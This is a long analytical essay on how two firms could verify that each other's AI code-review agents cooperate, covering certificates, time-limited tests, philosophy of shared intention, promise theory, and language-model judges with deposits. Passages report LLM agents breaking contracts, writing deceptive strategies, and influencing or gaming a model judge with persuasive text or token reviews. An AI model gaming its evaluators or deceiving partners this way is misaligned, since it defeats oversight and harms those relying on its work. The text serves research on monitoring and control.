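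The result about confidentiality carries over to equal care if the secret is the name of the firm that submitted the change. Suppose A posts "looks fine" at once on its own firm's changes, but on B's only after solving a puzzle. A treats the firms differently if and only if the puzzle has no solution. B can't tell whether its review will never come or is merely slow, so a missing comment can't prove unequal treatment the way two conflicting comments can. The earlier 2-safety version avoided this problem by ignoring a run that falls behind.

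Pérez-Acle also proves which rules about visible behaviour allow a certificate for every compliant program. They are the rules for which some finite record of events always shows that a compliant program complies, and a computer can list the records that would show it. He therefore advises people to require a program to do something visible, such as publish a signed statement before it acts. The firms could require A to publish the code of its guard before its first merge. "Never" and "every" promises can't take this form without becoming weaker.

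Another of his programs resembles FairBot, but it searches for a certificate that it will itself never perform the forbidden operation, and performs the operation if it finds one. If certificates are always truthful, none can exist for this program, so it searches forever and never performs the operation. A gatekeeper that demands a certificate will never admit it. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks certificates, so any truthful set of rules fails to certify some compliant program about as long as its own checker.

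### What a time limit buys

If each program may run for at most T steps, a gatekeeper can decide all three rules by running the program to the limit. For response, it must also restrict the test to a finite number of inputs. Pérez-Acle shows that no always-correct method, including reading the code, can be much faster in the worst case. He constructs a program that runs the gatekeeper's method on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. If the verdict comes well before the limit, the program has time to make it false. An always-correct method must therefore take about T steps on some program, ignoring the overhead of one program running another.

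A gatekeeper can be faster if it is allowed to leave some programs undecided, much as DupocBot defects against cooperators when it can't find a short proof that they will cooperate.

To see how often a finite test misses unsafe behavior in ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those performed the forbidden operation within the first few steps. A test that ran each program for 8 steps caught every unsafe program of length 4 but missed 30.2% of those of length 24. With 32 steps, it missed 0.2% of the longest ones, and with 128 steps it missed none at any length.

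The confidentiality test accepted no program that leaked the secret when it ran for 128 steps or more. But even at 4,096 steps it rejected a small share of compliant programs, at most 0.37% at any length. These programs all published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so the outputs looked different wherever the test stopped. A test for equal care could likewise fail two equally careful reviews that take different amounts of time.

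The results were very different when Pérez-Acle tried eight methods, each against a program built to contradict it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The method that ran the program to the limit was always right, and the other seven were wrong every time. The Goldbach program passed a safety test of a million steps. Random programs are also a poor model of a partner's agent, which may come from a competitor with a reason to make it look safer than it is.

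### Programs that a machine can recognise

The theorems rule out a procedure that certifies every compliant program. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, such as the proof that two FairBots cooperate. People can also build agents so that the important facts about them are easy to prove. Pérez-Acle states that his results are worst-case and that he doesn't claim the agents now in use fail.

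He proposes that the gatekeeper should stop trying to judge every program. Let O be the programs that it has an obligation to admit and P those that keep the rule. It then needs a checkable set A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

and it doesn't matter which other compliant programs A includes. If a machine can decide membership in A, the gatekeeper always reaches a verdict. Operating systems already use this approach for extensions to their core code. The verifier for eBPF, a technology for running such extensions, admits only those that it can prove safe, and rejects the rest even if they would have done no harm.

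The two firms could agree to cooperate with any agent whose merge commands all pass through one particular interpreter. Checking this requires examining the interpreter and its connections to the library, but not understanding the model inside. CliqueBot used a much narrower criterion and cooperated only with exact copies of itself.

A simple list can exclude many good programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on small finite systems, for which a computer can find the right verdict in every case. The simplest list for safety admits only systems that don't contain the forbidden operation. It covered 71.9% of the safe systems with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, where the simplest list admits only systems that publish nothing, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. An agent that can't merge or comment would pass both lists but be useless as a reviewer.

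Proof-carrying code allows a longer list of promises, because each program comes with its own proof and the gatekeeper only has to check it. The firm that wrote the agent has to produce that proof. If the firm wants its partner's cooperation, it has a reason to choose a design it can supply a proof for, and it can change the design if the proof is too hard.

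## Whether behaviour can show cooperation at all

Suppose each firm could check a proof that its partner's agent keeps some rule about messages, commands or results. Someone might still object that the proof isn't about cooperation. People who work together usually want the joint work to succeed and care whether their partner can manage its share. If that is what cooperation is, a rule about behaviour describes only what it usually looks like. The objection can be stated as an argument with three premises:

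1. A predicate on inputs and outputs gives the same verdict on any two agents with the same inputs and outputs.
2. Whether agents cooperate depends on their intentions towards each other.
3. Two agents can have the same inputs and outputs and differ in those intentions.

Therefore, no predicate on inputs and outputs is true of exactly the agents that cooperate.

Suppose one agent intends to work with its partner and another behaves identically without that intention. If only the first is cooperating, a correct predicate would have to accept it and reject the second, which premise 1 rules out. Hyperproperties can't distinguish the two agents either, because a set of runs still contains only inputs and outputs.

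Premise 1 is true by definition, but it covers only predicates on behaviour. CliqueBot compares source code, so it can distinguish two programs that always act alike. A predicate on a network's parameters could do the same, but the firms would need a reliable way to read intentions from those parameters.

### The same movements with different intentions

The philosopher John Searle gave a well-known example in support of premise 2. People sitting in a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. On another occasion, dancers in an outdoor ballet run to the same spot with the same movements. Only the dancers are acting together. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, concludes that the difference must lie in their intentions, and perhaps in other attitudes, because everything else is the same.

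In another of Searle's examples, business-school graduates have learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, and each sets out to help humanity by pursuing his own interests. Tieffenbach (2013) writes in *Invisible-hand explanations* that they have the same ultimate goal and know of one another's intentions but still don't act together. Searle used this example against Tuomela and Miller's definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, their definition requires each member of a group to intend to do his part, to believe that the conditions for success hold, and to believe that the members mutually believe this. The graduates seem to meet all three requirements.

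Suppose the graduates had made a pact on their last day to help humanity in this way. They would then be acting together, even if each went on to found the same company and make the same deals as before. This supports premise 2, but it doesn't quite establish premise 3. In making the pact, each graduate produced outputs that the others received as inputs, so a log that started on the last day of school would differ between the two cases. Similarly, the dancers had earlier received instructions from a choreographer. In both examples, the behaviour is identical only during the period described.

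Ludwig also shows that the right kind of intention isn't enough. He imagines three inmates of distant institutions who each dream that an angel has told them to help blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with accomplices they don't know. They escape, plant explosives on the same day by coincidence, and destroy the bridge. Each meant to act as part of a group, but they didn't destroy the bridge together intentionally. A complete log would help because it would record no contact between them.

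Philosophers disagree about what the intention to act together is. Searle's *Collective Intentions and Actions* (2010, first published in 1990) treats it as a primitive kind of intention that can't be analysed into individual ones. Ludwig thinks it is an ordinary intention with a particular content. If Ludwig is right, the firms could at least write down what each agent is supposed to intend.

Others doubt that the difference has to be an inner state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers influenced by Anscombe and Wittgenstein understand intention mainly through intentional action. It also mentions that people may jointly do something nobody intends, such as causing severe environmental damage. That example weakens the link between joint action and intention, but few people would call causing such damage cooperation.

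### What partners owe each other

Michael Bratman's 1992 paper *Shared Cooperative Activity* gives conditions that are easier to apply to two firms. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists three features: the participants respond to each other, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other. Responding to each other is not enough alone. Bratman (2022) observes in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that people who walk alongside others without colliding are responding to one another but aren't walking together.

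Bratman also requires each participant to intend that their detailed plans fit together. If one person plans to paint a house green all over and the other plans to paint it purple, they don't share an intention to paint it. Their plans can conflict at first, but both people must be disposed to resolve the conflict. They may have different reasons for taking part, as rival parties do when they pass a law together. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a review of Bratman's later book, adds that each must intend to reach the goal by way of the other's intention to reach it. An agent that used its partner's stolen password to merge both firms' changes would fail this condition.

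Margaret Gilbert's account is easier to express as events in a log. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a shared activity starts only when everyone openly expresses readiness to be jointly committed, and that nobody may leave or significantly change the plan without the others' agreement. A log could record the expressions of readiness and the agreement to let someone leave. However, some people find it implausible that a participant can never withdraw without the others' agreement.

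Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but a convoy has a goal of its own. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, ask what would go wrong if the drivers in a convoy had only individual intentions. Driver A intends to lead driver B until B knows the way home, and each knows that if he does his part, the other will too. If A realizes that he doesn't know where B lives, he has no reason to keep leading and may speed away. Even two considerate drivers can have trouble. If B stops because of a fault in his car, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may also keep driving a faulty car because he fears that A would misread a stop.

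Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint commitment that outlasts one partner's private discovery. It uses mutual belief, which means that both partners believe something, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. At first, the partners mutually believe that they haven't reached the goal and that both want to. Until they mutually believe that they have reached it, that they never can, or that their reason for pursuing it is gone, they must also mutually believe that each of them is in one of three states:

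- The partner doesn't believe that they have reached the goal, and still wants to reach it.
- The partner believes that they have reached it, and wants this to become a mutual belief.
- The partner believes that they can never reach it, and wants that to become a mutual belief.

A driver who privately discovers that the goal is impossible must give it up, but he is then committed to letting his partner know. Levesque and colleagues prove this from their definition, assuming he doesn't change his mind. They also assume that the partners can always establish the correct mutual belief, so the definition doesn't cover a partner who can't get a message through.

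They apply the same idea to contracts. A partner must be prepared to show that the work is done, so contracts usually name concrete deliverables, and a contract that only required someone to think about a problem would be strange. A log suits this part of their theory well but suits the other conditions less well, as the table shows for the date library.

| Condition | What a log could show | What it would leave open |
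|---|---|---|
| Responding to each other | B changes its plan after a message from A | Whether B would have changed it anyway |
| Plans that fit together | Two written plans that a program finds compatible | Whether either agent would fix a later conflict |
| Commitment to the joint activity | B says it will take part and continues after a setback | Whether B would continue if it had a better offer |
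| Commitment to mutual support | B helps when A asks | What B would do if A needed help but didn't ask |
| Telling the partner about an abandoned goal | B's firm cancels the task, and B tells A within an hour | Whether B has privately given up |
| Mutual belief | Messages and acknowledgements | Whether either agent believes them |

An agent's duty to tell its partner can be written as a temporal rule if an event, such as the cancellation of a task, triggers it. If the agent merely concludes that the work is hopeless, the trigger is a belief, and the log may show only a long period without messages.

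### Knowing that the other knows

Barke and Murali propose a simpler condition for AI agents: two agents may jointly commit to a plan only if each knows the plan and each knows that the other knows it. They intend this to prevent failed handoffs between an agent that plans and one that carries out the plan. It requires four facts, where K stands for "knows":

K_A(plan), K_B(plan), K_A K_B(plan), K_B K_A(plan)

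Two messages can establish all four. Agent A writes a plan and sends it to B, so B knows the plan and knows that A knows it. Once B's acknowledgement reaches A, A also knows that B knows the plan. But B doesn't know whether its acknowledgement has arrived. The convoy's drivers could go wrong at this level or any higher one, which is why Levesque and colleagues require mutual belief. If messages can get lost, each further acknowledgement adds a level but leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived. A notice board that both agents are known to read would avoid this problem.

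Whether a program can check the condition depends on what "knows" means. In the logics of knowledge described earlier, what an agent knows depends only on what it has observed and on which runs are possible, so if B receives a message that only A could have sent, B knows that A sent it. But an agent can receive a fact and ignore it, as happened in many of the failed CooperBench runs, and those agents might have met the formal condition.

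Barke and Murali suggest a related rule for beliefs, under which an agent may act on a belief only if it can be derived from the agent's observable history. A monitor could then check whether the trace contains enough evidence for the action, but not whether the agent acted because of that evidence.

### Everything an agent would do

According to Premise 3, agents with the same inputs and outputs can have different intentions. This is clearly true if "inputs and outputs" means a record of what happened. For example, no predicate on the early turns of a Diplomacy game could have distinguished Kramár and colleagues' tuned contract breaker from an honest player.

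But an agent also has a complete input-output function, which gives its output for every possible history of inputs. If the agent chooses randomly, the function gives the probability of each output. It covers what the agent would do if its partner made a mistake, lost its connection or became easy to cheat, even if none of this happens. The honest Diplomacy player and the contract breaker have different functions from the start.

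Many of the intentions in the philosophers' examples also affect this function. If the rain stopped halfway, the people in the park might turn back, while the dancers would finish the piece. A graduate who discovered that his selfishness helped nobody could quietly change his plans if he had made no pact, but he would have a reason to tell the others if he had made one. Levesque and colleagues likewise describe joint commitment largely by what each driver would do if something went wrong.

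Bratman's theory also gives some support to this view. He takes a shared intention to be a set of related individual intentions that coordinate action and planning and structure bargaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* describes his strategy as applying functionalism to groups. Functionalists identify a mental state by its role, meaning its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. Inputs and outputs alone therefore don't define the role, but two agents whose intentions play very different roles will usually act differently in some circumstance.

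Two agents may still have the same complete function but different intentions. Suppose one reviewer wants to help A's firm, and another wants to harm it but is convinced, whatever the evidence, that the way to harm a firm is to do exactly what a good partner would do. Both would write the same reviews in every circumstance, yet it seems wrong to say that the second reviewer is cooperating. Some would reply that a wish that could never lead to a harmful act isn't really a wish to harm. I find the example convincing enough to keep premise 3, but the difference in intention could never affect A's firm.

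A giant table that listed the right response to every possible history would respond just as a careful reviewer would, but it is hard to see how the table could intend anything.

The complete function is far too large to test. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 10^5000 possible inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens. For nearly all of these inputs, the firms could learn what the agent would do only from a proof based on its code, like the ones FairBot looks for. So the argument is strong against a predicate on logs and much weaker against a predicate on everything an agent would do.

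### Cooperation as kept promises

A firm may not need its partner to have any particular intention. If B reviews every change carefully and on time, A's firm gets a sound library whether B wants it to succeed or is just following instructions. A predicate could then be useful even if it doesn't define cooperation.

Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, takes a similar approach in promise theory, which dates from 2004 and grew out of software that manages data centres. The theory applies to people, programs and simple devices. It assumes that agents can't see inside one another and that an agent can make promises only about itself. The Löb argument similarly requires each agent to be able to do its part alone.

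In promise theory, cooperation between two agents takes two promises. One agent promises some behaviour, written +b, and the other promises to accept it, written −b. They cooperate only on what both promises cover. For example, if B promises to review all changes within two days, and A promises to use B's reviews only for changes to the date parser, their cooperation covers only reviews of date parser changes within two days. Burgess contrasts this with an imposition, which is like throwing a ball to someone without arranging it first. A contract combines many promises in both directions, and each party signs the whole set.

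The firms could log most of this. The offer and the acceptance are messages, and a deadline for a review is easy to check. But Burgess leaves each receiver to judge whether the other agent has kept its promise, so the two agents may disagree about what counts as a review. He warns that even agents built on the same language model may misunderstand each other, because each interprets words in its own context.

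Burgess still uses the word "intent", but he defines it as selecting, from several alternatives, a course of action whose outcome satisfies certain constraints. A car's automatic gearbox meets this definition. The definition applies to people and machines alike, but it leaves out much of what Searle's and Bratman's examples are about. On this account, an agent that keeps every promise while hoping its partner fails cooperates as well as any other.

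Because an agent can't look inside its partner, it has to decide how often to check on it. Burgess represents this with the formula

v = √(2(V_R − V_S − risk)/ρ)

Here v is the rate of checking, V_S is the receiver's assessment of how reliably the sender will keep its promise, and V_R is the receiver's assessment of its own effort in accepting that promise. The remaining terms are the risk the receiver is willing to accept and ρ, a measure of its involvement. If the receiver accepts no risk, it checks twice as often when the gap between V_R and V_S is four times as large. Burgess bases the formula on an analogy with energy in physics, so it is a way of thinking about trust rather than a measured law.

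Burgess also holds that the receiver is responsible for relying on a promise, because it could have arranged other sources. This is reasonable advice for designing a system, but two firms would probably want their contract to assign some of the loss to whoever broke a promise. He regards moral blame as a subjective human assessment that people can formalize only through norms or laws.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

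Someone who thinks intentions matter can reply that reliable conduct is enough only in circumstances the firms foresaw. Suppose B is reviewing a change to the date parser and notices that A's firm has accidentally published a password in an unrelated file. The agreement doesn't cover passwords. An agent that only keeps its promises could finish its review without mentioning the password, while one committed to supporting its partner would warn A at once. A's firm would much rather work with the second agent, although both have kept every promise.

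Levesque and colleagues make a similar point about the convoy. The drivers keep each other in sight and signal when B knows the way, but they don't need to agree to each of these actions in advance, because the actions should follow from what it means to act together. A list of required signals would be longer than the commitment and would still be incomplete.

This is a good reason to care about intentions, but it weakens the original argument. The intention matters to A's firm because it changes what B would do about the password. That change is part of B's complete input-output function, so an agent that would warn A and one that wouldn't are not the kind of pair premise 3 requires. The reviewer with the incurable false belief and a well-meaning reviewer are such a pair, but both would warn A about the password. A predicate on the complete function could therefore, in principle, detect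 the intentions that make a practical difference to a partner.

Even so, the firms can't write such a predicate by listing circumstances, because the important ones may be those they haven't imagined. They could require each agent to "tell your partner anything it would urgently want to know". That rule covers the leaked password without mentioning it, but a program couldn't check the rule against a log until somebody had said what the partner would urgently want to know in every case.

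## Conditions in ordinary language, decided by a model

An ordinary program can't check a log against the rule "tell your partner anything it would urgently want to know", but a court could apply it. If agent B finished its review without mentioning the leaked password, a judge could look at what B had seen and decide whether it should have warned A. A language model might make that judgment within seconds after every review, and the two firms could then leave their agreement in English.

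### Why agreements have gaps

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule, because drivers know what it requires before they set out. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, and a court may decide what it required only after an accident. Rules are easy to apply, but their writers have to foresee the cases. Contracts therefore add standards such as good faith, and law and custom supply terms that the parties didn't write down.

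In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) describe such gaps formally. They interpret a contract as a condition on everything that happens while the parties carry it out, together with a small permitted probability ε of failing that condition. The parties comply if their policies meet the condition with probability at least 1 − ε. A contract is incomplete if it leaves several policies open, as "Review every change properly" does. It is also incomplete if events can make the condition impossible to meet, as a three-day server outage would for "Review every change within two days".

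Language-model agents don't reliably write contracts that avoid these problems. In Sajja and colleagues' simulation, a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks, while prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing. The agents didn't add clauses for such events unless the researchers prompted them to. In one very unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairings of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. Agents also broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes. Instructions or incentives to keep their contracts reduced this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned considerably less.

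One remedy is to build agents that fill gaps in a contract as people do, by working out what law and custom would imply. The main difficulty is that each agent would then interpret its own contract. Agent A might conclude that custom allows cursory reviews of small changes, a reading that favours A's firm. Even an agent that understood custom perfectly couldn't replace a third party such as a court, which hears both sides, gives reasons and can make the loser pay.

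### Gaps found before and after signing

Armesto and Kolb prefer to find the gaps before an agent acts. They ask whether the agent knows what the task is, which evidence it may rely on, which methods it may use and who has to approve the result. Their example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." The agent needs to know when the traveller must arrive, and it needs current airline data, a way to release a fare it has put on hold, and a rule about which bookings require a person's approval. The closure gap for each of the four questions is the probability that the instructions don't answer it well enough for the action the agent would take.

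The actions that an agent may take without asking form what Armesto and Kolb call its delegation envelope. An action *a* is in the envelope if

Pr(*a* meets all four conditions) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

where R(*a*) is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. An agent that is 90% sure might be allowed to comment on a change but not to merge it.

Somebody has to supply the probability, and if the conditions are in English, it will probably come from a language model. The formula then only sets how sure the model must be. Armesto and Kolb accept that agents could game such estimates and that some norms are unwritten or disputed, and they report no experiments. They suggest a useful test, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning and comparing the two envelopes. Suppose the original wording permits ten actions, and the new wording permits nine of those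 and one other. The envelopes differ on two of eleven actions, which gives a stability of 1 − 2/11, or about 0.82.

A gap can also open after both firms have signed. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed statement of human values can keep a highly capable AI system aligned with them, because data about what people do can't establish what they ought to do, some values conflict in ways that no common scale can resolve, and use of the system changes what the words mean. For example, "transparency" might at first mean giving clear explanations. Once a system can write clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, the word covers two different things, and the old specification can't distinguish them.

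Spizzirri considers continual updating the most important objection and accepts part of it, but replies that the system still has a fixed target between updates. This is less worrying for two firms, whose agreement only has to work until they next revise it. Spizzirri also concedes that a fixed specification is often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor, and the agents for the date library could be limited and monitored in this way. But the argument does apply to a model that judges reviews. Unless someone retrains it, its standard for a proper review stays the same while the agents learn new ways to write reviews.

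### A learned judge inside a formal rule

A model judge is a language model that decides whether behaviour or a described policy meets a condition written in ordinary language. For the date library, the judge could receive the agreement, the changed code and the log of a review, and return "yes" or "no".

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks ways of specifying safe behaviour by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The examples in the last column apply the paper's levels to the date library.

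| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The firms agree on nothing |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | Engineers from both firms read the reviews |
| 2 | A black-box AI interprets ordinary language | A model decides whether a review was "proper" |
| 3 | People write formal rules for limited properties | "Nobody merges without approval" |
| 4 | A logical formula uses learned components for some concepts | "Nobody merges without a review that a network rates as thorough" |
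| 5 | AI writes the parts of a formal specification and people audit them | Engineers audit a model's definition of each step of a review |
| 6 | People write formal rules for comprehensive properties | Engineers define a proper review completely |
| 7 | The specification covers everything people might want | No example is short enough |

A model judge on its own is at level 2, and the temporal rules over messages and tool calls are at level 3. Level 4 combines them. In the example, ordinary logic checks that the review came before the merge and covered the same version of the code, and the model decides only whether the review was thorough.

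A network with fixed parameters, exact arithmetic and no random sampling is a program, and it always halts if the length of its answer is limited. So even when a condition is written in ordinary language, "Judge J returns yes on this trace" is a formal predicate, and anyone who has J can check it by running J again. But the firms have no way to prove anything useful about that predicate, because J is as hard to reason about as the agents themselves.

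Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a stand-in for a concept may match it well in normal situations but stop matching once an AI system optimizes for the stand-in. For example, a judge could rate ordinary reviews accurately but misjudge reviews that an agent wrote to get a high rating.

### Nine strategies in plain English

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) had models judge policies that people and AI models had written in prose. Glass points to a 2013 tournament in which programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma received one another's source code. Analysing the code was so hard that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly. Glass argues that if a modern entrant would ask a model to summarize the opponent's code, the players may as well exchange the summaries.

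In each round, one player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or keeps them all. A player that receives v units gets a payoff of ln(1 + v). Sharing therefore gives each player about 3.4, while taking gives the dictator 4.1 and the recipient 0. A model reads the game's rules and both strategies, applies the dictator's strategy, and answers "share" or "take". The experiment paired each of nine strategies, as dictator, with all nine as recipient, including a copy of itself, which makes 81 decisions.

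| Strategy | When the dictator shares | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | The recipient would share with Mirror | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | The recipient is cooperative but not overly generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | The recipient would share with a player that always shares | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | The recipient follows reciprocal norms of cooperation | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | The recipient seems cooperative or kind | 55.6 |
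| Universalizability | Copies of the recipient would share with one another | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | The recipient's own decision depends on whom it faces in a non-trivial way | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 made the original decisions, and two other models then judged the same 81 rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus on 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 78. Sol and Fable never both disagreed with Opus on the same round, so at least two of the three models agreed on every original decision.

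These figures are less reassuring when the easy rounds are excluded. A round needs no judgement if the dictator always shares or always takes, and very little if the recipient always does one or the other. In the other 49 rounds, both strategies depend on whom they face. The models disagreed on five of these, about one in ten, and on none of the easy rounds.

The disputed cases were all about what counts as cooperative. One was whether Intelligence, which rewards any recipient whose rule is complex enough, follows a reciprocal norm of cooperation. Two were about whether Anti-exploiter and Universalizability are "overly generous" and so deserve punishment from Cooperation coalition. In the last two, the models disagreed about how Chivalry and Conditional cooperator should classify each other. Two firms would probably need a judge for this kind of question, since they could settle the clear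 cases themselves.

Even if judges always agreed, strategies could still define cooperation differently. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards players that exploit others. Chivalry takes from any player that would take from Generous, so when Cooperation coalition and Chivalry meet, each takes from the other. Over two rounds, with each acting as dictator once, they get 4.1 each, whereas mutual sharing would have given them 6.9 each. The judge has applied both strategies correctly, but they are based on different views of how a cooperative player treats a third party.

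### "Share if they would share with me"

When two copies of Mirror meet, each shares if and only if the other would. This rule allows both to share or both to take, and nothing in Mirror's text determines which. The two merges that waited for each other had the same problem. FairBot avoids it by requiring a proof that the other cooperates.

The judge settled it instead. Glass reproduces Opus's reasoning for a round in which Mirror faces Universalizability. To apply Mirror, Opus had to work out what Universalizability would do in the dictator's place, and that depended on whether copies of Mirror would share with one another. Opus compared Mirror to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and concluded that they would. But tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent. Mirror has no first round, so the comparison doesn't show that its copies would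 share.

Glass acknowledges this and defends the decision by appealing to the author's probable intention. Someone who writes "I will treat you as you would treat me" presumably wants two such players to share. That reading is sensible, and a court might well adopt it. All three models decided that two Mirrors share, but they may have learned this from the same literature on tit for tat.

If the firms' agreement tells each agent to "review their changes as carefully as they would review yours", two token reviews comply as well as two full ones do, so the firms shouldn't rely on a judge to favor full reviews. They could add that each agent gives full reviews until the other stops. Another solution is to use a condition like Chivalry's, which depends on how the recipient would treat a player that always shares. When the recipient is Mirror, this has a definite answer, so the loop never starts.

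### Models that read programs

A less radical approach keeps the programs but has a model read them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. Because a name such as "TitForTat" reveals much about a program's strategy, they also tested versions without comments or informative class names, and versions with every name scrambled.

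| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. They still misjudged at least one program in nine. Newer models would probably do better, but the researchers found the correct answers by running each program for ten rounds, and a careful player would do the same here.

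In a second experiment, pairs of agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds of a game. Between games, each agent read its opponent's program and wrote a new one, for ten generations in total. The researchers told some agents to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. The programs themselves inspected the opponent's code mostly in the first generation. After that, the agents adapted by rewriting their programs between games.

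Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used a model, GPT-4o, as a judge in this experiment. It decided, among other things, whether each program was a feint, meaning that its main purpose was to mislead. The judge had the agent's own description of its strategy, which the opponent never saw. A partner with only the code would have found this question harder.

Lin and colleagues likewise have a model interpret a partner's program instead of searching for a proof. The model, o4-mini, writes a program in response and revises it after test runs. In three games with three moves each, the agents quickly reached the best joint outcome, even where each could lose 30 points if they chose different moves. They did less well in a grid game where both agents had to stand next to the same food and pick it up at the same moment, and their average results rose and fell from one revision to the next.

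In all these games, the players finally choose from a short list: share or take, cooperate or defect, one of three moves, or a step on a grid. The model makes a policy easier to read, but the payoffs already define what counts as cooperating. Sajja and colleagues use catering contracts, which are richer, but they translate the text into formal constraints before checking compliance, and payments and deliveries are easy to count.

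None of these experiments had a model judge whether a three-hundred-line change received a proper review. The closest evidence comes from Cao and colleagues' study of customer service, in which GPT-5 judged whole transcripts. The researchers confirmed nearly all the violations it marked in the airline tasks, but that doesn't show how many it missed.

### Compared with a proof

Glass regards tolerance of paraphrase as the main advantage of a judge over a proof. The advantage is large over CliqueBot, which compares source code, but smaller over FairBot, which tolerates rewriting if it can still find a proof. A judge can also work with texts that nobody could prove anything about, such as "share with players who seem kind", and handle cases that nobody listed, such as the leaked password.

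In exchange, the firms lose soundness. A judge can't guarantee, as FairBot's proofs do, that a partner will cooperate, and each retry gives it another chance to err. Suppose J accepts 3% of token reviews, independently each time. If an agent may submit twenty token reviews for the same change, there is a 46% chance that J accepts at least one. With a limit of three attempts, the chance is about 9%.

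Conditions decided by a model also lose reproducibility. Two firms that check the same proof get the same result, but a language model that samples its words may give different answers to the same question, and the company that runs it may replace it. The judge changed in eight rounds of Glass's tournament because Claude Fable 5's security filter mistook Chivalry's harmless text for a cyberattack. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged those rounds instead. A firm in a dispute might object to such a change.

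The most serious loss is that agents can influence the judge through the text they write, whereas a comment in a program can't make a correct proof checker accept an invalid proof. In the discussion below the original call for entries, *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a commenter predicted that the most successful strategies would be texts that make a model favour them. The organizer replied that he reviewed entries by hand and rejected clear attempts to give the judge instructions. This works for nine short documents but not for thousands of reviews, and it doesn't catch a text that is merely persuasive. The incentive to persuade is strong even in Glass's small game, because a dictator gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. Strategy authors therefore gain more from making a good impression on other dictators than from getting their own decisions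 right.

Testing the judge gives only limited assurance. If J rejects all of 300 token reviews, the firms can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of reviews drawn from the same source. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar inference about a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help. That inference may stop being valid if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Agents that learn what J accepts would undermine the firms' estimate in the same way.

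### What could still be proved

The firms can't prove that J recognizes a proper review, but they can prove a good deal about the software that consults it. Suppose every merge has to pass through an interpreter that first sends the review to J. The code of the interpreter, which is ordinary software, could then establish that:

- nobody merges a change before J returns "yes"
- J receives the complete log, and the agent can't edit it first
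- J is the model both firms agreed on, with the same parameters and instructions
- no agent submits more than three reviews of one change

The second and third of these matter as much as the first. An agent that could choose J's input might leave out the file it never opened. If each firm used its own judge, "yes" could mean something different to each, as C did to the two programmers with the disks.

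These are all limits on what an agent may do, but the firms also want the reviews to happen. The Löb argument requires each agent to be able to meet its specification whatever its partner does, but no agent can be certain that J will accept its review. The firms could get around this with a deposit. Let P be the sentence "by the deadline, either J has accepted A's review or A's deposit has gone to B". Software that holds the deposit can make P true without help from B, and its code is simple enough for us to prove that it will. Each agent could then pay its deposit once it finds a proof that the other will meet the corresponding condition.

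Whether this leads to full reviews depends on the size of the deposit, f. In the invented payoffs used earlier, a full review costs the reviewer 4 and a token review costs 1. Let *a* be the probability that J rejects a full review and *b* the probability that it accepts a token one, with one attempt per change. A full review is then the cheapest choice if

f > 3/(1 − *a* − *b*) and f > 4/(1 − *a*).

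The first condition makes a full review a better choice for the agent than a token one, and the second makes it better than losing the deposit without reviewing. If both error rates are 10%, a deposit of 4.5 is enough, so even a fairly unreliable judge could make full reviews the best choice. If agents learn to write token reviews that J accepts 60% of the time, the deposit has to exceed 10, and at 85% it has to exceed 60. Once J accepts token reviews as often as full ones, no deposit is large enough.
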